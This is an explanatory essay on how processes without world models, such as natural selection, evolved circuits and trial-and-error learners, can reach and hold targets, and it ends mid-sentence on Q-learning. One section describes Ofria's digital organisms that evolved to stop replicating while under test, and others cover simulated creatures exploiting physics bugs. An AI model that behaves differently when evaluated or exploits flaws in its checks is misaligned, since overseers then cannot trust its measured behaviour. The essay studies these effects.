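# Can processes that do not model the world control outcomes?

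## What do modelling, selection and control mean?

Natural selection and trial-and-error learning produce results that look planned, though neither forecasts anything. Natural selection, for example, shapes flowers to fit the insects that pollinate them. Researchers in control theory, evolutionary biology, learning theory and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what makes something an agent with goals) have asked how such processes get their results, and whether anything can control events well without a model of the world. They disagree partly about what "model" and "control" mean.

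*Optimisation* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) compares two ways of defeating a defence. A hacker trying to get into a secure computer system works out what a move would do before making it, and drops most ideas without trying them. A population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic without any such prediction. The drug kills most of the cells, but a few happen to carry a variation that lets them live, and their descendants take over. Douglas calls the hacker's method predictive optimisation and the bacterial one selective optimisation.

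A model, or world model, is a part of a system whose states represent states of the system's surroundings, and which the system can use to predict the results of an action. The hacker's knowledge of the network is an example. A planner predicts the results of several possible actions and uses those predictions to choose one. Optimisation is broader and includes any process that pushes results up some ranking. Selection means trying many candidates and keeping those that score well. Control means steering one unfolding course of events towards a target despite disturbances. A process without a model can optimise, select or control only by using what has actually happened, because it cannot predict the results of an action.

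Douglas thinks people confuse predictive processes with selective ones because human brains see intention in things as readily as they see faces. The confusion matters because a planner that finds the door locked will look for a window, whereas behaviour shaped by selection tends to fail once conditions differ from those that shaped it. People can also easily underestimate how much search went into a selected result, because the search is over and left no computer behind. Douglas's social example is the political extremist who claims that "the system" exists to keep people from ever owning a house. He says such people are often right that things are suspiciously well set up against them, but they overestimate how much of it anyone designed.

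Many cases, such as dog breeding, combine prediction and selection. Douglas counts a thing as predictive if it makes predictions or if something that makes predictions built it. This would make a thermostat predictive, although it foresees nothing. The definition seems too broad for deciding whether control needs a model. The engineer who designed the thermostat had a model, but the question is whether the thermostat needs one too.

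A commenter also objected to his classing gradient descent as a selective process. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers in the direction that lowers the error. The commenter pointed out that it keeps no population and culls nothing. Another replied that each adjustment is in effect the best of all the small steps available, and that natural selection and gradient descent both work locally, with little or no foresight. The objection seems right about the mechanism, but both processes lack foresight, which is the property at issue.

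### Putting a number on optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure how much optimisation has gone on, and he worked it out further the next month in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by preference. Count those at least as good as the one that came about, and compare that with the number of all outcomes. The smaller the share, the smaller the target. A logarithm turns the share into bits:

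optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the process reaches the best one, the share is 1 in 1,024 and the power is 10 bits, because doubling 1 ten times gives 1,024. Reaching the second best gives 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good and the share is 1 in 512. Twenty bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

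Yudkowsky wanted the measure to cover natural selection as well as minds, and it does, because it doesn't depend on the method used. It doesn't depend on the resources used either. Someone who draws outcomes blindly out of a hat, putting each one back, needs 1,024 draws on average to get the best of 1,024, and each further bit doubles that number. A planner with a good model might need only one attempt, but both score 10 bits. One commenter remarked that by this measure the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide by the resources used and reserve the word "intelligence" for the result, so he can say that evolution does a great deal of optimisation and still call it stupid by human standards.

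The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, and they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore restates the measure with a default distribution. The power is the logarithm of one over the probability of doing at least this well with no action, or with some default action. If the best of the 1,024 outcomes would have come about one time in four anyway, reaching it is worth 2 bits. A commenter on it gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Someone who knows how likely a taco is in each place already knows most of what they would use the measure to find out. This objection is strong, because outside games and other small formal domains a figure in bits depends heavily on the assumptions behind it, and Yudkowsky himself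 accepts that exact measurement is not feasible there.

Measuring optimisation also requires a ranking of outcomes by preference. We can ask a hacker what she wants but not a bacterium, and an observer who is free to invent preferences could present any behaviour as highly optimised. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute a goal only when doing so improves predictions. It is much easier to predict that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, will win than to predict its moves, so attributing the goal of winning to it adds information. A coin that always lands heads can be predicted just as well without supposing that it wants to.

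### Many candidates or one path

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that Yudkowsky's number lumps together two different things, selection and control. His standard example of selection is simulated annealing, a computer method that repeatedly constructs a candidate solution and gets a score for it. A selection process can produce any candidate in the space, trying one does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and can steer, but flies only once. Every adjustment affects both where the missile ends up and what remains possible afterwards, and by the time the full result is known, it is too late to correct anything.

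*Control vs Selection* (2024) compares the missile with an imaginary teleporter that could jump to any point in space and back, and so could find the target by trying different places. A builder also has two options, which are to compare several blueprints and build the best one, or to start building and make changes along the way.

Choosing a baseline is even harder for controllers. Simulated annealing chooses from a definite set of candidates, so one can compare its output with a random pick from that set. A missile takes only one path, so its target is small only relative to flights that never happened, and somebody has to decide which of those flights to count.

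Demski tried to define the difference between selection and control exactly but did not quite succeed. The best criterion he found was that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control, but he felt that this left something out. He also considered the rule that earlier choices in selection leave later options unchanged. A gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds meets that condition, yet every pull wins or loses real money, and Demski counts the gambler's problem as one of control. Perfect feedback is not enough to make a process selection either, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

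The essay was a reply to a write-up on mesa-optimisers, which are optimisers that can arise inside a trained AI system. The write-up reserved the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally among options, using an objective explicitly represented inside them. This definition sensibly excludes bottle caps, but Demski was concerned about what else it excludes, and he went through a graded series of cases.

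The bottle cap ranks lowest. It holds the water in, perhaps very well, but has no real sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both, and a rule for correcting the temperature. Real thermostats contain an explicit target temperature, but Demski adds that one can imagine similar devices with so many sensors and responses that no single part represents the target. Plants are like this, since they achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings, yet nobody can point to a part that represents the goal. A guided missile may also have a simple model to track its target's location, though it probably steers by fixed formulae and does not compare alternative flight paths (Demski says he is not sure about actual missiles). Only the chess program searches, by considering many moves and evaluating each before it plays one.

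The missile is the most useful rung here because it shows that something can have a model without planning. It can track a moving target without comparing the results of different actions. The plant achieves a lot without any search that anyone has found. Demski thought that things become "agent-like" somewhere below the chess program, but did not say where.

The chess program combines selection and control. It acts as a controller because it must play each real game well and cannot take back moves, but internally it selects among moves in a model of the game. Its search can do no better than the model allows, while the result depends on the actual board. Demski compares the difference between the model and the board to that between a map and the territory. Selection can also be used to produce a controller, as when engineers test many versions of a robot's controller in a physics simulation.

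A reader who builds control systems objected that Demski made control sound like a poor substitute for search. The best way to heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit is to leave the heater on while the water is too cold, so nobody needs to try out different patterns of switching it on and off. On this view, people search when they do not yet know which way an action pushes things, and build a controller once they do. This is a fair account of engineering, but it does not explain where the knowledge comes from when there is no engineer.

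### Flint's test from the outside

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimisation in terms of the whole system, without identifying a separate optimiser inside it. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by looking for the number x at which (x² − 2)² is smallest. It starts from a guess of 1.0, computes the slope there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If the guess is overwritten with another number mid-run, the next step begins to correct for the interference, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint says every basin has an edge, but this basin is smaller than he allows. He counts every number the computer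 can store as a possible start, but from a negative guess the same steps lead to minus the square root of two, and at exactly zero, where the slope is zero, the program halts.

A ball in a valley passes the test because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Colliding billiard balls also fail, since a nudge to one of them changes where they come to rest. The bottle cap fails because its target set, the water being inside the bottle, is no smaller than its basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. A tree passes because it can sprout a new trunk if the old one is cut at the base, although it cannot be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

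Yudkowsky measures how improbable the final state is, while Flint asks whether the system would reach that state again after being disturbed. The two tests can give opposite results. A lucky billiards break that leaves the balls in a wanted pattern scores many bits on Yudkowsky's measure but fails Flint's test. The ball in the valley passes Flint's test but scores zero bits if the default is what happens when nobody interferes.

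Flint does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target must be. He says that the universe as a whole, moving towards maximum disorder, might count as an "extremely weak" optimising system, so the definition has no sharp boundary. But it does not refer to a system's internals, so we can apply it to a ball, a tree and a robot without deciding whether any of them contains a model. They differ in the range of disturbances they can absorb. A barrier across the slope stops a ball on its own, but a capable robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. We can then investigate whether a system without a model can absorb a very wide range of disturbances.

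### Where natural selection fits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists Darwin's ingredients for natural selection: variation in a population, at least some of it heritable, and a struggle for existence that in effect picks out the variations that help their bearers survive and reproduce. Demski readily treats this as selection. A plain filter accepts some things and rejects others once. Natural selection is powerful because it repeats this filtering. But Demski concedes that it fails his own best criterion for selection, because it looks much more like a process in which every result along the way counts.

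One commenter argued that evolution has several features of a controller. It gets poor feedback, each step starts from what earlier steps left behind, it cannot go back, and most possible organisms are out of reach. It also works directly on the world without a map, and it has no final output separate from the process itself. The only feature of selection the commenter found was that evolution tests a huge number of organisms in parallel.

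Natural selection fits the description of selection for a population and of control for a lineage. A population contains many variants at once, and those that leave descendants persist, which is selection under any definition. A lineage has a single history, and its extinction is final. Demski suggests near the end of his essay that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, and natural selection is a good reason to agree with him.

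Planners and evolving populations both try many candidates, but only planners can try them in a model, where failure does little harm. When a chess program rejects a bad move, it loses only a little computing time, because the move existed only in the model. In natural selection, a bad variant is a living thing that dies or leaves no offspring.

### Three things that "controlling an outcome" can mean

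In the weakest sense, a process controls an outcome if it reaches a target, regardless of how many attempts it takes or what resources they use. The resistant bacteria control outcomes in this sense, which is the only one Yudkowsky's bits measure.

A stricter sense of control requires holding the target under disturbance, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. Flint's definition centres on this requirement. A process can reach a target without holding it. For example, a search may find an excellent design for a bridge and do nothing to keep the bridge standing in a gale. Holding a target usually allows for errors that are small enough to correct, so a room can be a degree too warm for ten minutes without harm.

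The most demanding sense is reaching the target on the first attempt, when a miss is final. Demski describes how selection turns into this as the burden of testing each candidate grows without limit. The process can no longer filter candidates, so it has to produce one and try to make it good. A hacker who will set off an alarm with the first wrong move is in that position. A single bacterium that meets a new drug is too, and it dies unless it already carries the right variation, whatever happens to the population. An observer could still mistake repeated attempts for success on the first, because an "outcome pump", an imagined mindless device that resets time until the wanted thing happens, would seem to everyone else to have succeeded at the first try.

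## How does natural selection reach results it cannot foresee?

Natural selection is a cycle of copying in which no step depends on the future. Lehman, Clune and colleagues point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that the cycle doesn't require any particular material, so it can run in computer memory as well as in living cells.

In a flask of bacteria, a few DNA copying errors change how many descendants a cell leaves, and daughter cells usually inherit these changes. Variants that leave more descendants therefore become more common in the next generation, where new errors arise and the process repeats. Selection needs variation to act on, and the variations must be inherited for an advantage to outlast the cell that has it. If all variants reproduced equally well, their proportions would change only by chance.

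A variant spreads because of its current effects, even if it later acquires a different use. Lehman and colleagues mention feathers, which, according to a leading theory, first helped dinosaurs regulate their temperature and were only later used for flight. If the theory is right, partly evolved wings were useful at every stage, even before they allowed flight.

### The arithmetic of a spreading variant

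Suppose that carriers of a variant leave 1 + s offspring for every one that other individuals leave, and that carriers make up a share p of the population. The average is then 1 + ps. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on selection and agency, gives the general rule, known as the replicator equation: a type's next share is its present share times its own fitness, divided by the average fitness. For a single variant this becomes

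p′ = p(1 + s) ÷ (1 + ps)

If a variant has a one per cent advantage (s = 0.01) and its share, p, is 0.1%, that share rises to only 0.101% in a generation. Even at 50%, where the share grows about fastest, it gains only a quarter of a percentage point. Each generation multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by 1.01. Going from 0.1% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about a million, which takes about 1,390 generations. That is about seven months for bacteria that divide six or seven times a day, and nearly 35,000 years for people, at 25 years a generation.

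The Price equation, named after George Price, extends the bookkeeping to any measurable trait. Write z for an individual's trait, w for its number of offspring, w̄ for the average of w, and Δz for the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w Δz) ÷ w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait also have more offspring. The other term accounts for imperfect inheritance by averaging the difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. Suppose half the birds in a population have 10 mm beaks and one chick each, and the other half have 12 mm beaks and three chicks each. The covariance is 1 and the average number of chicks is 2, so selection lengthens the average beak by 0.5 mm, from 11 to 11.5. If chicks' beaks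 turn out 0.2 mm shorter than their parents', the gain is 0.3 mm. If the trait is the presence or absence of a variant and inheritance is perfect, the equation reduces to the recursion above.

Every quantity in the Price equation describes parents and offspring that already exist. The equation is true of any population by definition, so it cannot predict how beak length will covary with number of offspring in the next generation. If long beaks become a handicap next year, that covariance becomes negative and selection shortens beaks again.

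The recursion leaves out luck, which matters most while a variant is rare. A new variant starts in one individual, which may leave no offspring however good the variant is. If the number of offspring varies at random around a mean of 1.01 (a Poisson distribution), that individual has a 36% chance of leaving none. The variant's chance of lasting is roughly 2s, so it eventually dies out about 98% of the time. Most small improvements are therefore lost, and one is likely to spread only if similar mutations keep occurring. According to *Fruit of Preterition*, fitness differences outweigh chance roughly when the size of s times the effective population size is at least 1. In a population of 100, chance outweighs advantages much smaller than 1%.

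The essay also describes how selection can look farsighted. In its example, tribes settle either in rich gardens, where fitness is 10 but a plague kills everyone in one generation out of a hundred, or on a poor heath, where fitness is always 1.1. Garden tribes do far better on average and predominate for a while. But a tribe has only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations in the gardens and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000, so in the long run only the heath tribes are left. They predominate because the plague killed the others, though an observer arriving late might conclude that they had foreseen it. A kind of disaster that has never struck cannot have had this effect. According to the essay, such "bet-hedging" is common in nature, but more spectacular sacrifices of short-term gain are rare.

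### Why cumulative selection differs from luck

The spread of one variant doesn't explain how a process without foresight produces something as improbable as an eye. Richard Dawkins illustrated the answer in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that produces a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. Producing the right one scores 133 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. A computer drawing a billion random strings a second would need more than 10²³ years on average.

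Dawkins's program starts from a random string and makes many copies with occasional errors. It then breeds the next generation from the copy that most resembles the target. It needs only tens of generations because it keeps partial successes. If one could test each position separately, 27 tries for each of the 28 positions, or 756 in all, would always be enough. Blind drawing has to get every position right at once, which means finding one string among 27^28 possibilities.

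The information needed also sets a minimum number of generations, because cumulative selection builds up an improbable result gradually. Picking one copy out of 100 supplies at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so a program that keeps the best of 100 in each generation needs at least 20 generations to collect 133 bits.

The usual objection is that the program is given the answer in advance. It compares every string with the finished line, while nature has no finished eye to compare half-made ones with. Dawkins said that the program was misleading in this respect. The objection shows that the program is not a model of evolution, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because keeping partial successes requires only that a slightly better string score slightly better, whatever the source of the scores. In nature the score is the number of offspring, and light-sensitive skin can raise it without reference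 to a future eye.

But natural selection can reach such results only if the intermediate steps are beneficial, or at least not very harmful. If the program scored only complete lines, it would do no better than drawing at random.

### A circuit that no designer drew

Adrian Thompson encountered this condition while evolving electronic hardware at the University of Sussex. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he reports that early attempts failed when the score measured only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. He succeeded with a score that rewarded very small improvements.

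The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire, and limited the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring. Many people thought the task couldn't be done. The circuit had no clock or outside components, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, whereas the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

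Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, fed it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the others were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The best circuit of the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550 the waveforms were, in his words, "utterly absurd to a digital designer", and by about generation 4,100 the circuit worked without visible fault. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

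Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers work hard to keep such effects out of their circuits because they need to understand how the components interact. A person designing Thompson's circuit on paper would have had to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it.

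Lacking a model was an advantage here, because a process that tests real objects can use any effect that changes the score, including effects a planner could not use because its model omits them. Thompson also thinks a human designer would have needed much more silicon, although he admits a genius might prove him wrong.

Evolution fitted the circuit to the conditions of its tests. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which the population had evolved, but its output wavered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another circuit scored within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The population could adapt to the new location because it still contained variety and he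 let it keep evolving.

When variants are tested in a simulation, selection can exploit its errors as readily as its accurate physics, because the simulation is their only environment. In one case collected by Lehman and colleagues, an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. In another, simulated swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the resulting calculation errors propelled them at unrealistic speeds.

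### Twelve flasks and an unused food

Thompson and Dawkins each decided what would count as success, but Richard Lenski set no such goal in his long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Blount (2011) describes the design in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*. In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations from a single clone. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold (6.64 doublings) before they run out of glucose. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers can revive ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. The populations have passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

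The twelve populations evolved in many of the same ways. All twelve became fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. They all evolved larger cells, grew faster on glucose, and lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar that the medium doesn't contain. Blount reports that the same genes often mutated in several flasks, although usually at different places in the gene. So selection can bring separate populations to similar results without aiming at them.

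The medium also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. *E. coli* cannot take up citrate where oxygen is present, which microbiologists have long treated as a defining trait of the species. A cell that could do so would have a large food supply to itself. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that no population evolved this ability for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations occurred in each. Shortly before generation 31,500, one population produced a cell that grew weakly on citrate. Improved versions became dominant after generation 33,000, and the population's size increased several-fold.

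The change may have taken so long because it needed one extremely rare mutation, equally unlikely in every generation, or because it depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. Blount tested these explanations by reviving frozen cells from different dates and letting them evolve again. He found no citrate-users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 × 10¹² cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often, though still very rarely. This is good evidence that the change depended on earlier mutations, since a single rare mutation should have appeared as often in early clones as in late ones.

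Genome sequencing showed that the decisive step was a DNA duplication that put a silent gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that is active in oxygen. Further copies of this new arrangement then strengthened the initially weak ability to use citrate. This later strengthening was ordinary cumulative selection, because each extra copy gave an immediate advantage. Selection could not have favored the preparatory mutations for eventually making citrate available, so they must have been useful for something else or have survived by luck.

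Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how researchers have used the result in arguments about historical contingency. Their group had earlier selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained it in far fewer generations. That weakens any claim that the ability is almost impossible for *E. coli* to evolve. It doesn't explain away the replays, which compared early and late clones from the same population, and it fits the rule that selection is fast when conditions favor the steps. In Lenski's flasks, selection mainly favored better growth on glucose. A planner with an adequate model of the cell could have noticed the citrate on the first day, but Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that only one of the twelve populations used it after 30 years. Their explanation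 is that a population had to keep its potential for the change until competition subsided.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying computer programs, tried to prevent one kind of improvement and inadvertently selected for a way around his test. The programs could perform tasks that sped up their execution, and so their replication. Ofria wanted to study their robustness to harmful mutations, so he needed replication rates to stay level.

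Ofria made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a time and then began to rise. He eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement, but they replicated quickly everywhere else.

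Ofria changed the test so that its inputs had the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms had evolved to perform the rewarding tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and half of its kind could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage as it lived, and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

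The programs did not need to represent the test, or Ofria, to behave in a way that looks like deception. Mutations produced programs that reacted to inputs in many different ways. The test deleted those that replicated fast while being tested, so the only fast replicators left were those that did not replicate fast during the test. Selection favoured programs that survived the test just as it favours organisms that survive any other cause of death.

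Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection is evidence that such results are possible and varied, but not of how often they occur. They do say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### How many bits can selection add?

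Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure what selection has achieved by comparing the probability of each outcome with selection, ψ, and without it, φ:

D = Σ ψ log₂ (ψ ÷ φ)

If selection fixes one of the four DNA letters at a site where chance would have made all four equally likely, D is 2 bits. The formula is close to the version of Yudkowsky's measure that uses a default distribution, but the default is less arbitrary here. The default is the same population with the same mutation and random sampling, but no differences in fitness. D also reflects how repeatable evolution is, because it is large when selection would push replicate populations to the same unlikely result.

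In an asexual population of 1,000, a new variant with no advantage takes over one time in 1,000. A one per cent advantage raises this to about one time in 50. Putting both figures into the formula gives about 0.06 bits for each mutation with this advantage that arises. This is small because the variant still dies out 98% of the time.

Selection also requires some individuals to leave fewer offspring than others. Hledík and colleagues measure this variation in relative fitness as C = Σ x w log₂ w, where x is a type's share of the population and w is its fitness relative to the average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1 bit. C has an upper bound because no organism can have unlimited offspring.

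Motoo Kimura in 1961 and Robert Worden in 1995 concluded, as Hledík and colleagues summarise them, that the strength of selection limits how much information a species can gain per generation. If selection removed half of each generation, the species would gain at most 1 bit each time. David MacKay argued in 2003 that populations can exceed this limit through recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits him with showing that selection gathers information faster with recombination than with reproduction from a single parent. Recombination can bring useful variants that arise in different individuals together in the same descendant, whereas in an asexual population their lineages compete and one of them is lost.

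Hledík and colleagues prove a more general limit:

gain per generation ≤ k × N × average C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 where selection acts on both parents. This limit is higher than the early one by a factor of about N, and the two differ because of the strength of selection. Kimura and Worden used deterministic models, which leave out chance. Suppose that a useful variant appears in one individual out of 100 and that only this individual breeds. The variant takes over in one generation, which yields log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6 bits, matching the one-to-one ratio of the early limit. But most of the possible gain has gone into making the variant spread abruptly, and only its final success counts as information. Under weak selection, the variant becomes more or less common much as it would by chance, and selection only changes the odds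 that it eventually takes over. Each unit of cost can then yield up to N bits.

For a species like ours, with an effective population of 10,000, two parents under selection and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, the new limit allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that is 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold, whereas the early limit would allow 30,000. Hledík and colleagues do not think the larger figure was ever reached, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions reversed some of its gains. Their limit describes what selection could do under ideal conditions, so it is poor evidence of how fast any real species adapted.

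Their result is compatible with the noise threshold in *Fruit of Preterition*, even though they find selection most efficient at strengths below that threshold. Below it, selection cannot reliably determine the fate of a single variant. But many traits depend on thousands of sites in the genome, and a slight bias at each can add up to a large and dependable shift in the trait.

Hledík and colleagues show this in a simulation of maintaining information, which also requires selection because mutation keeps destroying what selection has built. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, where one version of each site raised fitness by one per cent. Selection was too weak to pass the threshold at any single site. The population still settled at 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per site, and maintaining it took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. At the rate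 that applies to strong selection, the same amount of selection would have maintained less than 2 bits.

This is control in the sense of holding a target against disturbance, in this case mutation. Earlier work by J. B. S. Haldane and Manfred Eigen had estimated that selection can maintain at most about 1/μ working sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. Using a measure of cost from control theory, Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection with free recombination can maintain about N ÷ [μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost, which is usually far more. The advantage shrinks without recombination. Chris Watkins showed that an asexual population cannot maintain more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however high the cost, so something close to the old limit still applies to bacteria like Lenski's, which never exchange genes. Nobody has yet proved a general limit on maintenance for populations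 that do exchange genes.

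## How do trial-and-error learners reach results they cannot foresee?

Natural selection improves a population by removing the variants that do badly. An animal can also improve within its own lifetime, by repeating what has worked. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied this by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and push at everything until it happened to work the catch, then get out and eat the food outside. Its escape times fell over later trials, but gradually and unevenly. Thorndike argued that if the cat had understood the catch, its times would have dropped suddenly and stayed low.

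Thorndike generalised this into the law of effect. If satisfaction closely follows a response to a situation, the connection between the situation and the response becomes stronger, so the response is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The law doesn't require the cat to represent the catch, the door or how one moves the other. It resembles natural selection in that behaviour varies and its consequences determine which variations recur. Critics called the law circular, because "satisfying" might just mean "whatever strengthens responses". In response, Thorndike defined a satisfying state separately, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to keep.

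### A machine that rewires itself

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1952) asked what kind of mechanism could improve in this way when none of its parts has any notion of the goal. His example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. At first it may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or dab at it with a paw, but later it sits where it is comfortably warm. Ashby treated adaptation as a kind of stability, in which the things that matter to survival, such as body temperature, stay within limits.

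To test the idea, Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, which pushes their magnets. The connections determine whether the pushes bring the magnets back to the centre or drive them further out. A rotary switch in each unit sets some of these connections. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches offer 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch moves again every two or three seconds for as long as the magnet stays that far out.

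The homeostat therefore changes its wiring when things go badly and leaves it alone otherwise. Ashby tested this by reversing a connection by hand. In one trial the first new setting restored stability, and in another the first three failed and the fourth worked. He also tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine, and it found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. He compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons backwards. An ordinary automatic pilot connected this way would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its connections until it found some that levelled the plane.

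This is control in the sense of holding a target despite disturbances, and the homeostat does it without predicting anything. But it can correct an error only after making it. If the magnets could reach a state that suddenly released a powerful spring and dragged them off centre, the homeostat would not avoid that state, because no magnet goes out of bounds until the spring is released. Ashby called such a jump "lethal" and noted that animals have the same weakness, which is why traps and tasteless poisons work. The homeostat also doesn't retain earlier adaptations, so if it adapts to one environment and then to a second, it has to start from scratch when it returns to the first.

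Ashby later wrote that every isolated, deterministic system moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* rightly calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle.

### How long random search takes

Ashby saw that the homeostat's method would fail in a large system. Suppose a random setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, and the machine takes one second on average to find a stable one. Finding a single setting that is stable in three independent environments would then take about a minute and a half, and finding one that is stable in twenty would take about 300 billion years.

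He then compared three ways in which a system of 1,000 parts might become stable, if each part has an even chance of success in any second. If all the parts must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they settle one after another, and each keeps its setting once it has settled, the wait is 1,000 × 2 seconds, about 33 minutes. If they all search at the same time and each keeps its own success, a typical part needs two seconds and the slowest of the thousand about eleven. (The book prints 8 minutes and half a second for the last two cases, which doesn't match its own formulas, but the contrast is just as great.)

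The same arithmetic applies to Dawkins's program, which found its line from *Hamlet* quickly because it kept partial successes. Ashby's physical example was crystals. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules and could never form if they all had to fall into place at once, but a single molecule can join a crystal that has already begun to grow.

The homeostat cannot keep partial successes in this way because each of its units affects all the others, so a change that steadies one magnet may upset another. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat in a simulated robot and found that adding units made it slower. Parts that never affect each other cannot coordinate, so complete separation doesn't work either. A learner driver who swerves while changing gear has to learn to steer and change gear independently, but steering still needs eyes and hands to work together.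 Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system needs parts whose connections are partial and temporary. Trial and error can therefore solve a large problem in reasonable time only if the problem breaks into pieces that the learner can get right more or less separately.

### Passing rewards backwards

Delayed rewards make the search harder, because the learner may not know which of its actions earned them. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information to spread over millions or billions of decisions. If nothing else is available, the only general remedy is to run many businesses and see which decisions are common among the survivors, which works but is extremely slow and expensive.

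Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a cheaper remedy. The best-known version is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, long before he proved the limit on asexual populations. A Q-learner keeps a number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates how much reward will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After every step the learner corrects the number:

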